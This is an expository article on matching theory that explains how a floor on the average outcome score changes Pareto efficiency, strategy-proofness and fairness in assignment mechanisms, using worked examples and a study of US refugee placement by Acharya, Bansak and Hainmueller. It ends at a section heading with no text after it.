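# Pareto efficiency and fairness in constrained matching: what a minimum average outcome costs people in preferred places

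## Matching, Pareto efficiency and the effect of a floor on average outcomes

Matching theory studies how to assign people to places when prices do not determine the assignment. For example, a government places refugee families in cities, a school district places children in schools, and an army places new officers in its branches. People have preferences, but each place has a limited number of seats, so someone has to decide who gets them. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley founded the field in 1962 with a paper on college admissions and marriage. Economists and computer scientists have since worked out which assignment rules miss chances to make people better off, which ones give people a reason to lie about their preferences, and which good properties no single rule can have together.

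The planner often has its own aim. *Group fairness in dynamic refugee assignment* (Freund, Lykouris and colleagues, 2023) describes resettlement agencies that estimate each arriving family's probability of finding work in each location, then look for the assignment with the highest average. A planner who also cares about the families' wishes can follow them as far as possible while keeping the average predicted outcome at or above a chosen floor. Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2020) proposed a rule of this kind for refugee families and kindergarten pupils in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*. The floor rules out some assignments, often those in which most people get their first choice. Pareto efficiency, the usual standard for a good assignment, then has to be defined relative to a new reference point, and the loss to the people assigned has to be measured.

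### Agents, places and scores

An agent is a person or family that the planner must assign to exactly one place. A place is a city, school or post with a fixed number of seats, called its capacity. Each agent ranks the places from best to worst, and the ranking is strict if it has no ties. A matching assigns every agent to a place, and it is feasible if no place takes in more agents than it has seats. Standard models assume that agents care only about their own place, and not about who else goes there. This is a simplification for refugees who have friends among the other arrivals.

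An outcome score is the planner's number for how well a given agent would do at a given place, for example the predicted probability of employment. Scores and rankings can point in different directions: a family may put first a city where cousins live and jobs are scarce. In the notation of Acharya and colleagues, gᵢ(l) is the score of agent i at place l, and μ(i) is the place that agent i gets in the matching μ. With n agents, the matching meets a floor ḡ if

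(1/n) · Σᵢ gᵢ(μ(i)) ≥ ḡ.

A feasible matching is acceptable if it passes this test. Capacities limit the average that any feasible matching can reach, and if the planner sets ḡ above that limit, no acceptable matching exists.

### Pareto efficiency and choosing in turn

One matching Pareto dominates another if no agent likes it less and at least one agent likes it more. A matching is Pareto efficient if no feasible matching dominates it. This is a weak requirement. If there are as many seats as agents and everybody ranks the places in the same order, every full assignment is efficient, because one agent can move up only by pushing another down. Brandt, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* that some assignments are inefficient unless all agents have the same preferences.

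Serial dictatorship, also known as a priority mechanism, is the simplest way to reach an efficient matching. Agents choose in a fixed or random order, and each takes the place she most prefers among those that still have a seat. *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair* (Hamdan, 2026) lists variants that institutions use to assign college dormitories, school seats, civil servants' postings and cadets' army branches. The rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no agent can get a better place by misreporting her preferences. Earlier choices determine which places remain when an agent's turn comes, and her own report only selects one of them. This argument fails if the planner lets the order depend on the reported rankings, because agents could then misreport to get an earlier turn.

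Abdulkadiroglu and Sonmez (1998) proved in *Random Serial Dictatorship and the Core from Random Endowments in House Allocation* that, when preferences are strict and capacities are the only limits, a matching is Pareto efficient if and only if serial dictatorship produces it under some order of the people being matched.

The proof is short when each place has one seat, a case that *Optimizing over Serial Dictatorships* (Caragiannis and Rathi, 2022) also treats. Suppose some matching dominated the outcome of a serial dictatorship. The first agent already has her favourite place, so the dominating matching must leave her there. The second agent has his favourite of the remaining places, so he must stay too. The same argument applies to each later agent, so nobody moves, which contradicts the assumption that the new matching dominates.

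For the converse, we start with an efficient matching and look for an agent who holds her favourite of all the places. We put her first in the queue, set her and her place aside, and repeat with the remaining agents and places, adding each new agent to the end of the queue. This fails only if every remaining agent would prefer a place held by another remaining agent. If each of them points to the holder of the remaining place they want most, some of the pointers must form a cycle, because the group is finite. Everyone in that cycle could move to the place they want most without affecting anyone else, so the matching could not have been efficient.

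When capacities are the only constraint, a researcher can find every efficient matching by changing the order of the queue. Under other constraints, this method can miss some of them. Imamura and Kawase (2022), in *Efficient Matching under General Constraints*, give an example with three pupils, P, Q and R, and two schools. One school has a single seat. The larger school can take P and R together, but it can take Q only if neither of the others is there, perhaps because Q has bullied them. P and R both prefer the school with the single seat, while Q prefers the larger one. If P and R go to the larger school and Q takes the single seat, nobody gets their first choice, but no permitted rearrangement helps one pupil without hurting another. No queue can produce this matching, because the first pupil in any queue gets their first choice.

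Imamura and Kawase trace the difference to a structure called a matroid. The permitted sets of agent-place pairs form a matroid if the empty set is permitted, if every part of a permitted set is permitted, and if, whenever one permitted set is larger than another, the planner can add some pair from the larger set to the smaller one without breaking the rules. Seat limits have this structure, and so do separate quotas for different types of pupil. A positive floor on the average lacks it because the floor rules out the empty matching, which has a total score of zero. The guarantee that every Pareto-efficient matching can be produced by some queue order then no longer holds.

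### Efficiency within a permitted set

Once a planner has ruled out some matchings, there is a case for comparing the remaining ones only with each other, since nobody can carry out the others. Imamura and Kawase therefore call a matching in a given set efficient if no other matching in that set dominates it. Root and Ahn (2020), in *Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms*, use the same definition for any permitted set, which lets them treat problems as different as pairing up roommates and choosing one policy for everybody. Their framework fixes the permitted set before anyone reports a preference, so a floor fits provided that the planner computes the scores from records about the agents and not from the agents' rankings. Acharya and colleagues use the term "constrained efficiency" when the permitted set consists of the acceptable matchings.

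A small example shows how the notion behaves. Three agents face three places with one seat each.

| Agent | Ranking | Score at A | Score at B | Score at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | B, A, C | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | C, B, A | 60 | 50 | 40 |

The scores are percentages, say the chance of finding a job. Write 1A-2B-3C for the matching that sends agent 1 to A, agent 2 to B and agent 3 to C. Six matchings are feasible:

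| Matching | Average score | Choice that agents 1, 2 and 3 receive | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A-2B-3C | 33.3 | 1st, 1st, 1st | 1.00 |
| 1B-2A-3C | 40.0 | 2nd, 2nd, 1st | 1.67 |
| 1C-2A-3B | 46.7 | 3rd, 2nd, 2nd | 2.33 |
| 1A-2C-3B | 50.0 | 1st, 3rd, 2nd | 2.00 |
| 1C-2B-3A | 53.3 | 3rd, 1st, 3rd | 2.33 |
| 1B-2C-3A | 63.3 | 2nd, 3rd, 3rd | 2.67 |

Without a floor, every agent gets their first choice regardless of the order of the queue, and the average score is 33.3.

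A floor of 50 leaves three matchings: 1A-2C-3B, 1C-2B-3A and 1B-2C-3A. The first dominates the third, because agents 1 and 3 each do better and agent 2 goes to C in both. It does not dominate 1C-2B-3A, which gives agent 2 their first choice instead of their last. The constrained efficient matchings are therefore 1A-2C-3B, which agents 1 and 3 prefer, and 1C-2B-3A, which agent 2 prefers.

If the floor rises to 60, only 1B-2C-3A is still allowed, and it is constrained efficient because no other allowed matching dominates it. Agents 1 and 3 still prefer 1A-2C-3B, agent 2 is indifferent between the two, and all three prefer 1A-2B-3C. The agents' preferences are the same at both floors. 1B-2C-3A was inefficient at 50 and counts as efficient at 60 only because the better alternative is no longer allowed.

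For any number of agents, raising the floor can remove matchings from the permitted set but never add any. An undominated matching that meets the higher floor stays undominated, since any matching that could dominate it would already have been in the larger set. A dominated matching that meets the higher floor becomes constrained efficient if the floor rules out every matching that dominates it. The number of constrained efficient matchings can therefore rise or fall. In the example, there is one without a floor, three at a floor of 35, two at 50 and one at 60.

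A planner therefore also cannot use constrained efficiency to decide whether a floor is worthwhile. However severe the floor, if some feasible matching meets it, at least one matching is constrained efficient, and some procedures that let people choose in turn always find one. Going from 1A-2C-3B to 1B-2C-3A adds 13.3 points to the average score and moves agents 1 and 3 each one rank down their preference lists. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a point of predicted employment should count against a family's wish to live somewhere else, and comparing permitted matchings gives no information about that.

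### Four requirements under the name of fairness

In this literature, "fairness" can refer to at least four requirements: a floor on the average outcome, a minimum for each person, equal treatment of groups, and the absence of justified envy. Meeting the first doesn't guarantee any of the others, so a planner who defends an average floor as fair needs to say which kind of fairness they mean.

A minimum for each person limits the lowest score, whereas an average floor limits only the total. Under an average floor of 50, the matching 1A-2C-3B is acceptable even though agent 1 scores 20, the lowest score in the table, because agent 2's score of 80 makes up the difference. A personal minimum of 40 would exclude that matching and leave 1C-2B-3A and 1B-2C-3A. If every agent scores at least 40, the average is also at least 40, but the converse doesn't hold. A personal minimum also doesn't guarantee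 that people get places they like. In 1B-2C-3A every agent scores at least 50, but two of the three are in the place they like least.

Equal treatment of groups concerns the average outcome within each group, where a policy maker may define groups by country of origin, age or education. Freund and colleagues give an example with two groups of 50 refugees and two locations with 50 seats each. Members of the stronger group find work with probability 0.9 in Location 1 and 0.7 in Location 2. For the weaker group the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Everybody does better in Location 1, but a seat there raises the probability of finding work by 0.2 for someone in the stronger group and only 0.1 for someone in the weaker group. The overall average is therefore highest when the whole stronger group goes to Location 1 and the whole weaker group to Location 2, and 50 percent of the refugees find work.

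The same example shows that an average floor can even harm the weaker group. Splitting both groups evenly between the locations gives an average of 47.5 percent. A maxmin rule, which makes the average of the worst-off group as high as possible, sends the whole weaker group to Location 1 and gives an overall average of 45 percent. So any floor above 45 percent rules out the maxmin assignment, and a floor of 50 percent allows only the assignment that puts every member of the weaker group in the worse location.

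Freund and colleagues propose setting a minimum average for each group and then maximising total employment subject to those minimums. On real American and Dutch data, their methods reduced total employment by about 1 to 5 percent, compared with 10 percent for the maxmin rule in the toy example.

Justified envy can arise when places also rank agents. State or local law, for instance, may require a school to give some children priority over others. An agent has justified envy if she prefers a place to her own and someone with lower priority there holds it. Matching theorists often call a matching without justified envy "fair", which is confusing for people who come to the subject from the study of groups.

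In the earlier example with a floor of 50, the matching 1C-2B-3A is constrained efficient. Agent 1 is assigned to their last choice, C, so if they have priority over agent 3 at A, they have justified envy towards agent 3. Agent 3 would also prefer to swap, because A is their last choice and C is their first. But the swap would lower the average from 53.3 to 33.3, so the floor rules it out.

Even without a floor, no mechanism guarantees both Pareto efficiency and the absence of justified envy, an old result that Hamdan restates. An example with three pupils and three schools with one seat each shows the conflict. Pupil P ranks the schools Y, X, Z, while Q and R both rank them X, Y, Z. School X puts P first, then R, then Q. School Y puts Q first, then P, then R. Of the six possible matchings, only the one with P at X, Q at Y and R at Z is free of justified envy. It is not Pareto efficient,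 because P and Q would both gain by trading places and R would lose nothing. But if they traded, R would have justified envy of Q, who would be at X, where R has higher priority.

### Measuring what people give up

To measure the loss a floor causes, researchers compare a matching that satisfies it with one that does not. They use several measures, and the choice among them is important.

The most direct measure is the first-choice share, the fraction of agents who get the place they ranked first. In the three-agent example, it falls from 100 percent to 33 percent when the floor is 50, whichever constrained efficient matching the planner picks. The share does not show that 1C-2B-3A leaves two agents in their last choice, while 1A-2C-3B leaves only one.

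The top-three share, which Acharya and colleagues use, is the percentage of agents who get one of their three highest-ranked places. With only three places, it is 100 percent for every matching, so it cannot distinguish between them. It is informative with forty cities, but a family's drop from third choice to fourth lowers it as much as a drop from third to fortieth, and a drop from first to third does not change it.

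Average rank is the mean position of the assigned places in the agents' own rankings, so lower is better. It rises from 1 to 2 in 1A-2C-3B and to 2.33 in 1C-2B-3A. The measure takes every position into account, but it assumes that every step down a ranking hurts equally, which is hard to believe of a family that badly wants one city and is nearly indifferent among the rest. Averaging also conceals inequality, because a first and a third choice give the same mean as two second choices. Refugee families may know only a handful of cities, so Acharya and colleagues allow ties at the bottom of a ranking. An analyst then has to decide what rank to give a city that the family never placed.

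Another option is to count the agents whom the floor makes worse off. At a floor of 50, the count is two out of three in either constrained efficient matching, and at 60 it is three. The count doesn't measure how much worse off each agent is, and it requires a baseline matching for comparison. In the example the baseline is obvious, because one matching gives everybody their first choice. Usually, different queue orders lead to different efficient matchings, so the number of losers depends on which order the analyst uses as the baseline. A floor may also make some agents better off. When two families want the last seat in the same city, for instance, the floor may move the seat from one to the other.

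Finally, one can divide the highest total welfare possible without the constraint by the highest total possible with it. A ratio of 1 means no loss. This requires a utility for each agent at each place, in units comparable across people, which cannot be derived from rankings alone. If first, second and third choices are worth 3, 2 and 1, the floor of 50 reduces the best total from 9 to 6, a ratio of 1.5. With the same rankings, scores and floor, but choices worth 10, 9 and 8, the total falls from 30 to 27, a ratio of 1.11.

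In *The Price of Diversity in Assignment Problems*, Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017) apply the ratio to public housing in Singapore, where the constraint is a set of ethnic quotas rather than an average floor. Chinese households may take up to 87 percent of the flats in each block, Malay households up to 25 percent, and Indian and other households up to 15 percent. The price of diversity is the best total utility without the quotas divided by the best total with them. It is at most 1/0.15, or about 6.67, whatever the applicants want. This is because we can take the best matching without quotas and, wherever a group is over its limit in a block, remove the members who value their flats least until the group meets its quota. Each group then keeps at least 15 percent of its original value in every block.

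The simulated losses were far smaller than the bound. When applicants cared about distance to a preferred spot and that spot did not depend on ethnicity, the quotas caused almost no loss. A simplified version of Singapore's housing lottery, with 1,350 applicants for 1,350 flats, achieved at least 84 percent of the highest total utility possible without quotas. Most of that loss came from the lottery rather than the quotas, so comparing only the lottery with the ideal would wrongly attribute it to the quotas. Benabbou and colleagues had no survey of what applicants wanted, so they had to invent the utilities. Because the ratio adds everyone's utility together, it is the same whether a loss falls evenly on all applicants or entirely on one ethnic group.

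## How people can choose in turn while the average stays above a floor

Under serial dictatorship, early choosers can take places where they score badly, so the average can fall below the floor. To prevent this, the planner lets an agent take a place only if the other agents can still be assigned in a way that keeps the average high enough. Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2019) first described this rule, the constrained priority mechanism, in *Matching Refugees to Host Country Locations Based on Preferences and Outcomes*.

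### The procedure

Before anybody chooses, the planner fixes the outcome scores, the floor ḡ and the order of the queue. Each agent submits a ranking of the places, with ties allowed only at the bottom. For instance, an agent may rank five cities and leave the other thirty-five tied for last. A place is strictly ranked if the agent has not tied it with any other. The planner then works as follows.

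1. Find the feasible matching with the highest average score. If that average is below ḡ, stop.
2. Take the agents in order. Go down each agent's strictly ranked places from the top, and give her the first one that has a free seat and passes the floor test below.
3. If none of them passes, put the agent on hold and go on to the next.
4. After the last turn, assign everyone on hold at once, in the way that makes their total score as high as possible.

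For the floor test, suppose the planner is considering place l for agent i. Let P be the set of agents who already have a place, and α(j) the place of agent j. Let G be the highest total score that everyone else, on hold or still in the queue, could reach in the seats that would remain. Place l passes if

(1/n) · [ Σ_{j∈P} gⱼ(α(j)) + gᵢ(l) + G ] ≥ ḡ.

The planner has an acceptable way to finish the matching exactly when the best case for the others keeps the average at or above the floor. The procedure therefore never gets stuck, because such a way to finish still exists after every step. An agent who ranks every place strictly also never goes on hold, because any acceptable way to finish puts her somewhere, and that place passes the test.

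### How early choosers use up the slack

The slack is the gap between the highest total score still reachable and the total that the floor requires. In the previous section's three-agent example, 1B-2C-3A gives the highest total, 190. A floor of 50 requires a total of 150, so the slack at the start is 40. This table gives the highest total still reachable after the first agent in the queue takes a given place.

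| First to choose | Takes A | Takes B | Takes C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 150 | 190 | 160 |
| Agent 2 | 140 | 160 | 190 |
| Agent 3 | 190 | 150 | 120 |

Suppose agent 1 goes first and chooses A, their favourite. This lowers the best reachable total to exactly 150, the minimum allowed, so agent 1 gets A and no slack remains. Agent 2 would then like B, but that would leave C for agent 3 and a total of only 100. Agent 2 therefore has to take C, their last choice, and agent 3 gets B. The result, 1A-2C-3B, is the same if agent 3 chooses before agent 2.

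If agent 2 goes first, they take B and the slack falls to 10. Agent 1 wants A and agent 3 wants C, but granting either wish would again bring the total down to 100, so both get their last choice. The result is 1C-2B-3A.

Agent 3 cannot have C even when they go first, because the best total would then be 120, too low to meet the floor. They take B, which uses up the slack, and the result is 1A-2C-3B. So four of the six possible orders lead to 1A-2C-3B and two lead to 1C-2B-3A. In ordinary serial dictatorship the first agent always gets their favourite place, but a floor can prevent this, and a family may be refused a seat in the city it wants even though one is empty.

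A choice can also use more or less slack than the chooser's own loss of score. Compared with the highest-scoring matching, agent 1 loses 30 points by moving from B to A, and agent 3 loses 10 by having to move from A to B, so the choice uses 40. When agent 2 takes B, they lose 40 points, but agent 1 moves to C and gains 10, so the choice uses only 30. An agent therefore can't work out from their own scores alone which places they will be able to get.

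### Computing the test

With 100 agents and 100 places of one seat each, there are about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ feasible matchings, too many for the planner to try them all. The planner can still find G because this is a linear assignment problem. It can be set out as a table with one row for each agent who has no place yet and one column for each free seat, so a city with five free seats gets five columns. Each cell holds the agent's score for that seat. The planner must pick one cell in every row, never two in the same column, so that the total score is as high as possible.

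Researchers have had fast methods for this since the Hungarian algorithm of the 1950s. These methods run in polynomial time, meaning that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. Acharya and colleagues use the RELAX-IV solver, which finds the lowest total, so they enter each score's complement.

The number of such problems is also manageable. In the worst case, every agent tries all her strictly ranked places without getting one and goes on hold, so the table never shrinks. An agent with ties has at least two tied places, which leaves at most |L| − 2 strictly ranked ones, where |L| is the number of places. The planner then solves n(|L| − 2) problems of full size, plus one at the start and one at the end. For 561 families and 40 cities, n(|L| − 2) is 21,318. If each family lists only ten cities, it is at most 5,610.

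This speed depends on the floor applying to a single sum. If the planner sets a separate minimum for each of two groups, as Freund and colleagues propose, the completion with the highest total for one group may be poor for the other. A single maximisation then no longer shows whether an acceptable completion exists. People could still choose in turn in principle, but each check could become much harder.

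### Two proofs

Acharya and colleagues prove that the mechanism is constrained efficient and strategy-proof. Both proofs are short, but the agents on hold need some care.

An agent on hold never regains a better option. When she went on hold, no acceptable completion of the matching gave her a strictly ranked place. Later choices only fix more of the matching, so they can rule out completions but not add any. She therefore ends up in one of the places tied at the bottom of her ranking.

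For constrained efficiency, suppose that some acceptable matching μ dominates the mechanism's result.

- Go down the queue to the first agent who strictly prefers her place in μ. Everyone ahead of her must be exactly as well off in μ as in the result.
- Those ahead of her who got a strictly ranked place have the same place in μ, because they like no other place equally well.
- Those ahead of her on hold may be in a different tied place in μ. But at her turn the planner had not placed them yet, so μ was still a possible completion.
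- She prefers her place in μ to another place, so it can't be one of her tied bottom places. It is strictly ranked, and it passed the floor test at her turn.
- The planner gave her the best strictly ranked place that passed, so she cannot prefer the one in μ. This is a contradiction, and no such μ exists.

As in ordinary serial dictatorship, the mechanism is strategy-proof because an agent's own ranking does not affect which places she can get. The scores, the floor, the seats and the choices of those ahead of her determine which places pass the test at her turn. Whatever she reports, she ends up in one of these places, because the planner only completes the matching in an acceptable way. If she truly ranks at least one of them strictly, an honest report gives her the best of them. If all of them are tied at the bottom of her true ranking, she is indifferent between them and gains nothing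 by lying.

The proof assumes that the planner sets the floor without looking at the rankings. Acharya and colleagues mention that a planner could also run the mechanism at several floors and pick the result they prefer. This is risky because the rankings people report can then influence which floor the planner picks, so the proof no longer applies. Choosing the floor from an earlier year's data would avoid the problem.

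### Real ties and false ties

The mechanism allows ties only among an agent's worst-ranked places because ties higher up can make the matching inefficient, even without a floor. Suppose agent 1 likes A and B equally and dislikes C, while agent 2 prefers A to B. If agent 1 goes first and the planner breaks the tie by giving them A, agent 2 gets B. The matching is inefficient because swapping places would help agent 2 without hurting agent 1. When the ties are at the bottom, the planner avoids this by keeping the agent on hold until everyone else has chosen.

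An agent may also report a tie where she actually has a preference. By the argument above, she can't gain from this if she could have submitted her true ranking, but the matching may no longer be constrained efficient under the agents' true rankings. In the three-agent example with a floor of 50, suppose all three leave their forms blank. The planner puts everyone on hold and then picks the highest-scoring matching, 1B-2C-3A. Agents 1 and 3 would both gain by swapping places under their true rankings, and the floor allows the swap.

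A short form is worse, because it forces agents to report false ties. Acharya and colleagues expect governments to ask only for a limited number of top choices. If the floor in the same example is 52, only 1C-2B-3A and 1B-2C-3A are acceptable, so agent 1 cannot get A. Suppose the form has room for one place. If agent 1 goes first and honestly names A, they go on hold, agent 2 takes B, and agent 1 ends up in C, their last choice. They would have got B by naming it. Agents with a short form therefore have a reason to leave out places they expect to be refused, and the mechanism is strategy-proof only if the form has room for every place an agent can tell apart from the rest.

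### A compromise that no order reaches

When people choose in turn and the average must stay above a floor, there can be a constrained efficient matching that no order of choosing produces. Acharya and colleagues show this with an example of two agents and three single-seat places.

| Agent | Ranking | Score at A | Score at B | Score at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | A, C, B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

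The floor is 0.45, so the two scores must add up to at least 0.9. Whoever chooses first takes A, their first choice, since the other agent can still bring the total to 1.0 by going to their third and last choice, which is then their only option. The result is 1A-2B if agent 1 chooses first and 1C-2A if agent 2 does.

But 1B-2C also has a total of 1.0, and it gives both agents their second choice. No acceptable matching dominates it. To make either agent better off, the planner would have to put that agent in A, and meeting the floor would then require giving the other their last choice. All three matchings have an average score of 0.5 and an average rank of 2, so the planner can't use either measure to choose between them. A planner who wants to keep people out of their last choice would pick 1B-2C, but no queue order produces it.

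The loss can be large if second choices are nearly as good as first ones. If first, second and third choices are worth 10, 9 and 1, the compromise is worth 18 in total, but choosing in either order gives only 11. When capacities are the only limit, by contrast, some order always reaches the matching with the highest total value, as long as the values agree with the rankings. Caragiannis and Rathi derive this from the theorem of Abdulkadiroglu and Sonmez.

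A planner can still check whether a matching is constrained efficient when no queue produces it. For each agent in turn, the planner allows that agent only places she likes better than her current one, allows everyone else only places they like at least as much as their own, and computes the highest total score. If that score meets the floor for any agent, the matching that achieves it dominates the current one. Otherwise the current one is constrained efficient. Under a floor, this check means solving n linear assignment problems. Imamura and Kawase study efficiency and Pareto improvements under general constraints, where a check this simple may not exist. Their example with the two schools also has an efficient matching that no queue produces.

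### Trading places under a floor

Repeated improvement leads to another kind of mechanism, in which agents start with a place and trade. The best-known one is top trading cycles, which Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974 and attributed to David Gale. Each agent points to the holder of her favorite remaining place. At least one cycle must form, and everyone in it takes her favorite and leaves. The others then point again. When each place has one seat and there are no other constraints, the mechanism is efficient and strategy-proof.

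One simple way to add a floor is to start from the matching with the highest average score and carry out trades until the next one would push the average below the floor. Everyone who has not yet traded then keeps their starting place. An example from Acharya and colleagues shows that a person can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. Agent 1 starts in A, agent 2 in B and agent 3 in C, and the floor is 0.5. Agent 1 wants B, while agents 2 and 3 both want A. The only cycle is an exchange between agents 1 and 2, which would bring the average below the floor, so everyone stays put. If agent 1 pretends to want C most, they form a cycle with agent 3. The floor allows that exchange, so agent 1 gets C, which they prefer to A.

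The same thing happens in the three-agent example at a floor of 50, starting from 1B-2C-3A. With honest reports, all three agents form a single cycle that would give everyone their first choice, but the average would be 33.3, so the planner blocks it and agent 3 stays in A, their last choice. If agent 3 claims to want B most, agents 1 and 3 exchange places, the average is exactly 50, and agent 3 gets their second choice. The honest result is also inefficient, because this exchange would have helped agents 1 and 3 without hurting agent 2.

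The problem with top trading cycles is that the planner tests a whole trade at once, and an agent's report affects which trade is tested. In the constrained priority mechanism, the planner determines which places pass before looking at the agent's ranking. Acharya and colleagues do not rule out a better version of top trading cycles, but the simple modifications they considered either gave agents a reason to lie or were too hard to compute. *Top Trading Cycles with Indifferences under Matroid Constraints* (2026) covers constraints with matroid structure, which a positive floor on the average does not have.

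They also consider deferred acceptance, Gale and Shapley's procedure in which agents apply to places and each place provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest. It requires a ranking of agents for every place. If cities made these rankings themselves, some might discriminate against refugees of certain nationalities. If each city ranked people by outcome score, the cities would compete for the same people, and it is unclear what a national government would gain from that.

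### Which other mechanisms are possible

Root and Ahn show that choosing in turn works for any set of permitted matchings, not only one defined by a floor. Each agent chooses her favourite place among those that, together with the earlier choices, still allow at least one permitted matching. In this procedure, which they call a sequential dictatorship, the planner may decide who chooses next based on what earlier agents took. If all rankings are strict, the procedure is efficient within the permitted set and group strategy-proof, which means that no group can misreport together so that someone in it gains and nobody in it loses.

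The proof that no group can gain by lying adapts a short argument for two-sided matching in *Royal Processions* (2023). If a group's lie changes the result, the agent choosing at the first turn where the two results differ must belong to the group, since anyone outside it would have chosen the same place again. With an honest report, she got her favourite among the available places, which included the place she gets from the lie. The lie therefore leaves her worse off.

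With strict rankings, the constrained priority mechanism is a sequential dictatorship on the set of acceptable matchings, so it is group strategy-proof too. With ties, it is not. In the three-agent example at a floor of 50, suppose agent 1 goes first and is indifferent between all three places. The mechanism puts them on hold, agent 2 takes B, and agent 3 ends up in A, their last choice. If agent 1 claims to want A, they use up the slack, so agent 2 has to go to C and agent 3 gets B. Agent 3 gains, agent 2 loses, and agent 1 is no worse off. Agents 1 and 3 could agree to do this, although neither could gain by lying alone.

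Root and Ahn prove that sequential dictatorships are the only mechanisms that are both efficient and group strategy-proof for pairing up roommates and for handing out bundles of two or more objects. Other mechanisms also have both properties when each person is assigned a single house and there are at least two houses. Top trading cycles is one example. The same is true of school choice when there are at least two schools and no more seats in total than pupils.

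Their theorem for two agents covers every deterministic mechanism that is strategy-proof and constrained efficient. Such a mechanism gives both agents their favourite places if that combination is permitted. Otherwise, one agent gets their favourite and the other gets the best place compatible with it. In the example with a floor of 0.45, both agents want A, so one of them must get it. No such mechanism, whether or not it is a queue, can therefore choose the compromise 1B-2C. A planner who wants that compromise has to give up either strategy-proofness or constrained efficiency.

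The theorem also limits who can have precedence. The table shows the average score of each combination and marks the forbidden ones.

| | Agent 2 in A | Agent 2 in B | Agent 2 in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 in A | forbidden (one seat) | 0.5 | forbidden (0.3) |
| Agent 1 in B | forbidden (0.3) | forbidden (one seat) | 0.5 |
| Agent 1 in C | 0.5 | 0.9 | forbidden (one seat) |

If two forbidden combinations are in the same row or column, the same agent must have precedence in both. Suppose agent 1 had precedence when agent 1 wants A and agent 2 wants C, but agent 2 had precedence when both want A. If agent 2 ranks the places C, A, B and reports this honestly, they get B, the only place they can have while agent 1 is in A. By falsely claiming to want A most, they would get A, which they prefer to B.

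Without the floor, only the three combinations on the diagonal are forbidden. No two of them share a row or column, so the planner can choose who has precedence in each one separately, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 mechanisms. The floor forbids two more combinations, which link all five through shared rows and columns. The same agent must then have precedence in all five, so only the two queues are left.

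Other floors can allow mechanisms that aren't sequential dictatorships. In the three-agent example with a floor of 50, no acceptable matching puts agent 2 in A, so the planner can ignore A in agent 2's ranking. Conflicts between agents 1 and 2 then fall into two unconnected groups. In the first, agent 2 wants B and agent 1 wants A or B. In the second, both want C. The planner can give agent 1 precedence in the first group and agent 2 in the second, and send agent 3 to the remaining place. This mechanism is strategy-proof and constrained efficient, but it isn't a sequential dictatorship. Root and Ahn's test can show that such alternatives exist for a given floor and set of scores, but it doesn't list them all. Even for school choice where capacity limits are the only constraint, they know of no concise description of every mechanism that is efficient and group strategy-proof.

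## Refugee families in the United States: employment against preferred cities

Acharya and colleagues measured how requiring a minimum average employment level affects refugees' placement in preferred cities. They used records from the Lutheran Immigration and Refugee Service, one of nine agencies that resettled refugees in the United States. Refugees with family ties in the country go to the place nearest their relatives. The agency can send the others, called "free cases", to any city in its network. Officers identified the local offices that could meet a family's needs, such as an interpreter, and then usually picked the office that had filled the smallest share of its yearly capacity.

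The test covers the 561 free-case families, with 919 working-age members, who arrived in the third quarter of 2016. In the test, each of the roughly 40 cities in the agency's network had room for exactly as many of these families as the agency had actually sent there. A higher average score can therefore come only from changing which families go to which cities, not from sending more families to cities with plenty of jobs.

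### Scores and rankings from the same records

The records cover 33,782 working-age refugees who arrived between 2011 and 2016. They include whether each person had a job 90 days after arrival and whether they had left their assigned city by then. Acharya and colleagues computed the outcome scores from the job records and inferred the families' preferences from the departures.

The researchers trained a separate model for each city on the people whom the agency had sent there before the third quarter of 2016. Each model predicts a person's chance of having a job from age, sex, education, English, country of origin, date of arrival and whether the person was a free case. The researchers then applied every model to the new arrivals and averaged the predictions over each family's working-age members, giving each family one score per city.

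Nobody had asked the families where they wanted to live, so Acharya and colleagues trained a second set of models to predict the chance that a person would leave each city. They then ranked the cities for each family from the lowest chance to the highest. A family's first choice is thus the city that people like them seemed least likely to leave. The researchers kept only the top ten cities in each ranking and treated the other thirty or so as tied for last.

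### How many families lose a preferred city

| Assignment | Average employment | Families in one of their top three cities |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's actual placements | 34% (observed) | – |
| Choosing in turn, floor too low to matter | 41% (predicted) | about 25%, or 140 families |
| Choosing in turn, highest feasible floor | just under 52% (predicted) | about 15%, or 84 families |

Between the lowest and highest floors, predicted employment rises by almost 11 points and the top-three share falls by 10. For each point of employment gained, the top-three share falls by about 0.9 points on average, or five families. If large and small families gain equally, 11 points amount to about 100 more people in work, so roughly one family loses a top-three city for every two extra workers. In total, the number of families with a top-three city falls by 56, which is 40 percent of the original 140.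 This is a net figure, so more than 56 families may lose a top-three city while others gain one.

The 41 percent reflects the planner's placements as well as the families' preferences. Families who get none of their ten named cities go on hold, and the planner then places them by score. This step matters a good deal because many families want the same cities. When Acharya and colleagues repeated the exercise with full rankings, predicted employment at a low floor was 36 percent. The other five percentage points come from treating families as indifferent between thirty cities. If the families do care which of those cities they get, the extra employment comes at the expense of their preferences, and the top-three share doesn't measure that loss.

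The ten-place cut can also raise the top-three share when the floor is low. With a full ranking, a family that misses its ten favourites immediately takes its eleventh choice, which may use up a seat in a city that a family further back in the queue ranks second. With the cut, the family waits and the seat stays free. For any given queue, every family therefore has at least as good a chance of getting a city on its list with the cut as without it, so 25 percent may be somewhat too high for families with full preferences.

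The top-three share falls by an average of 0.9 points for each point the floor rises, but the decline is uneven. In the graph from the Acharya and colleagues working paper, the share hardly moves until the floor reaches about 44 percent, then falls increasingly fast. If the first three points of the increase have almost no effect, each of the remaining eight, up to 52 percent, lowers the share by about 1.25 points on average.

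A likely reason is that families at the front of the queue are placed while the popular cities are still empty, so they get most of the top-three places. A modest floor leaves enough slack for them and restricts only families near the end, whose favourite cities were already full. As the floor rises, the slack runs out earlier in the queue, and the planner begins to refuse families a top-three city that still has a free place.

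### What makes a floor expensive

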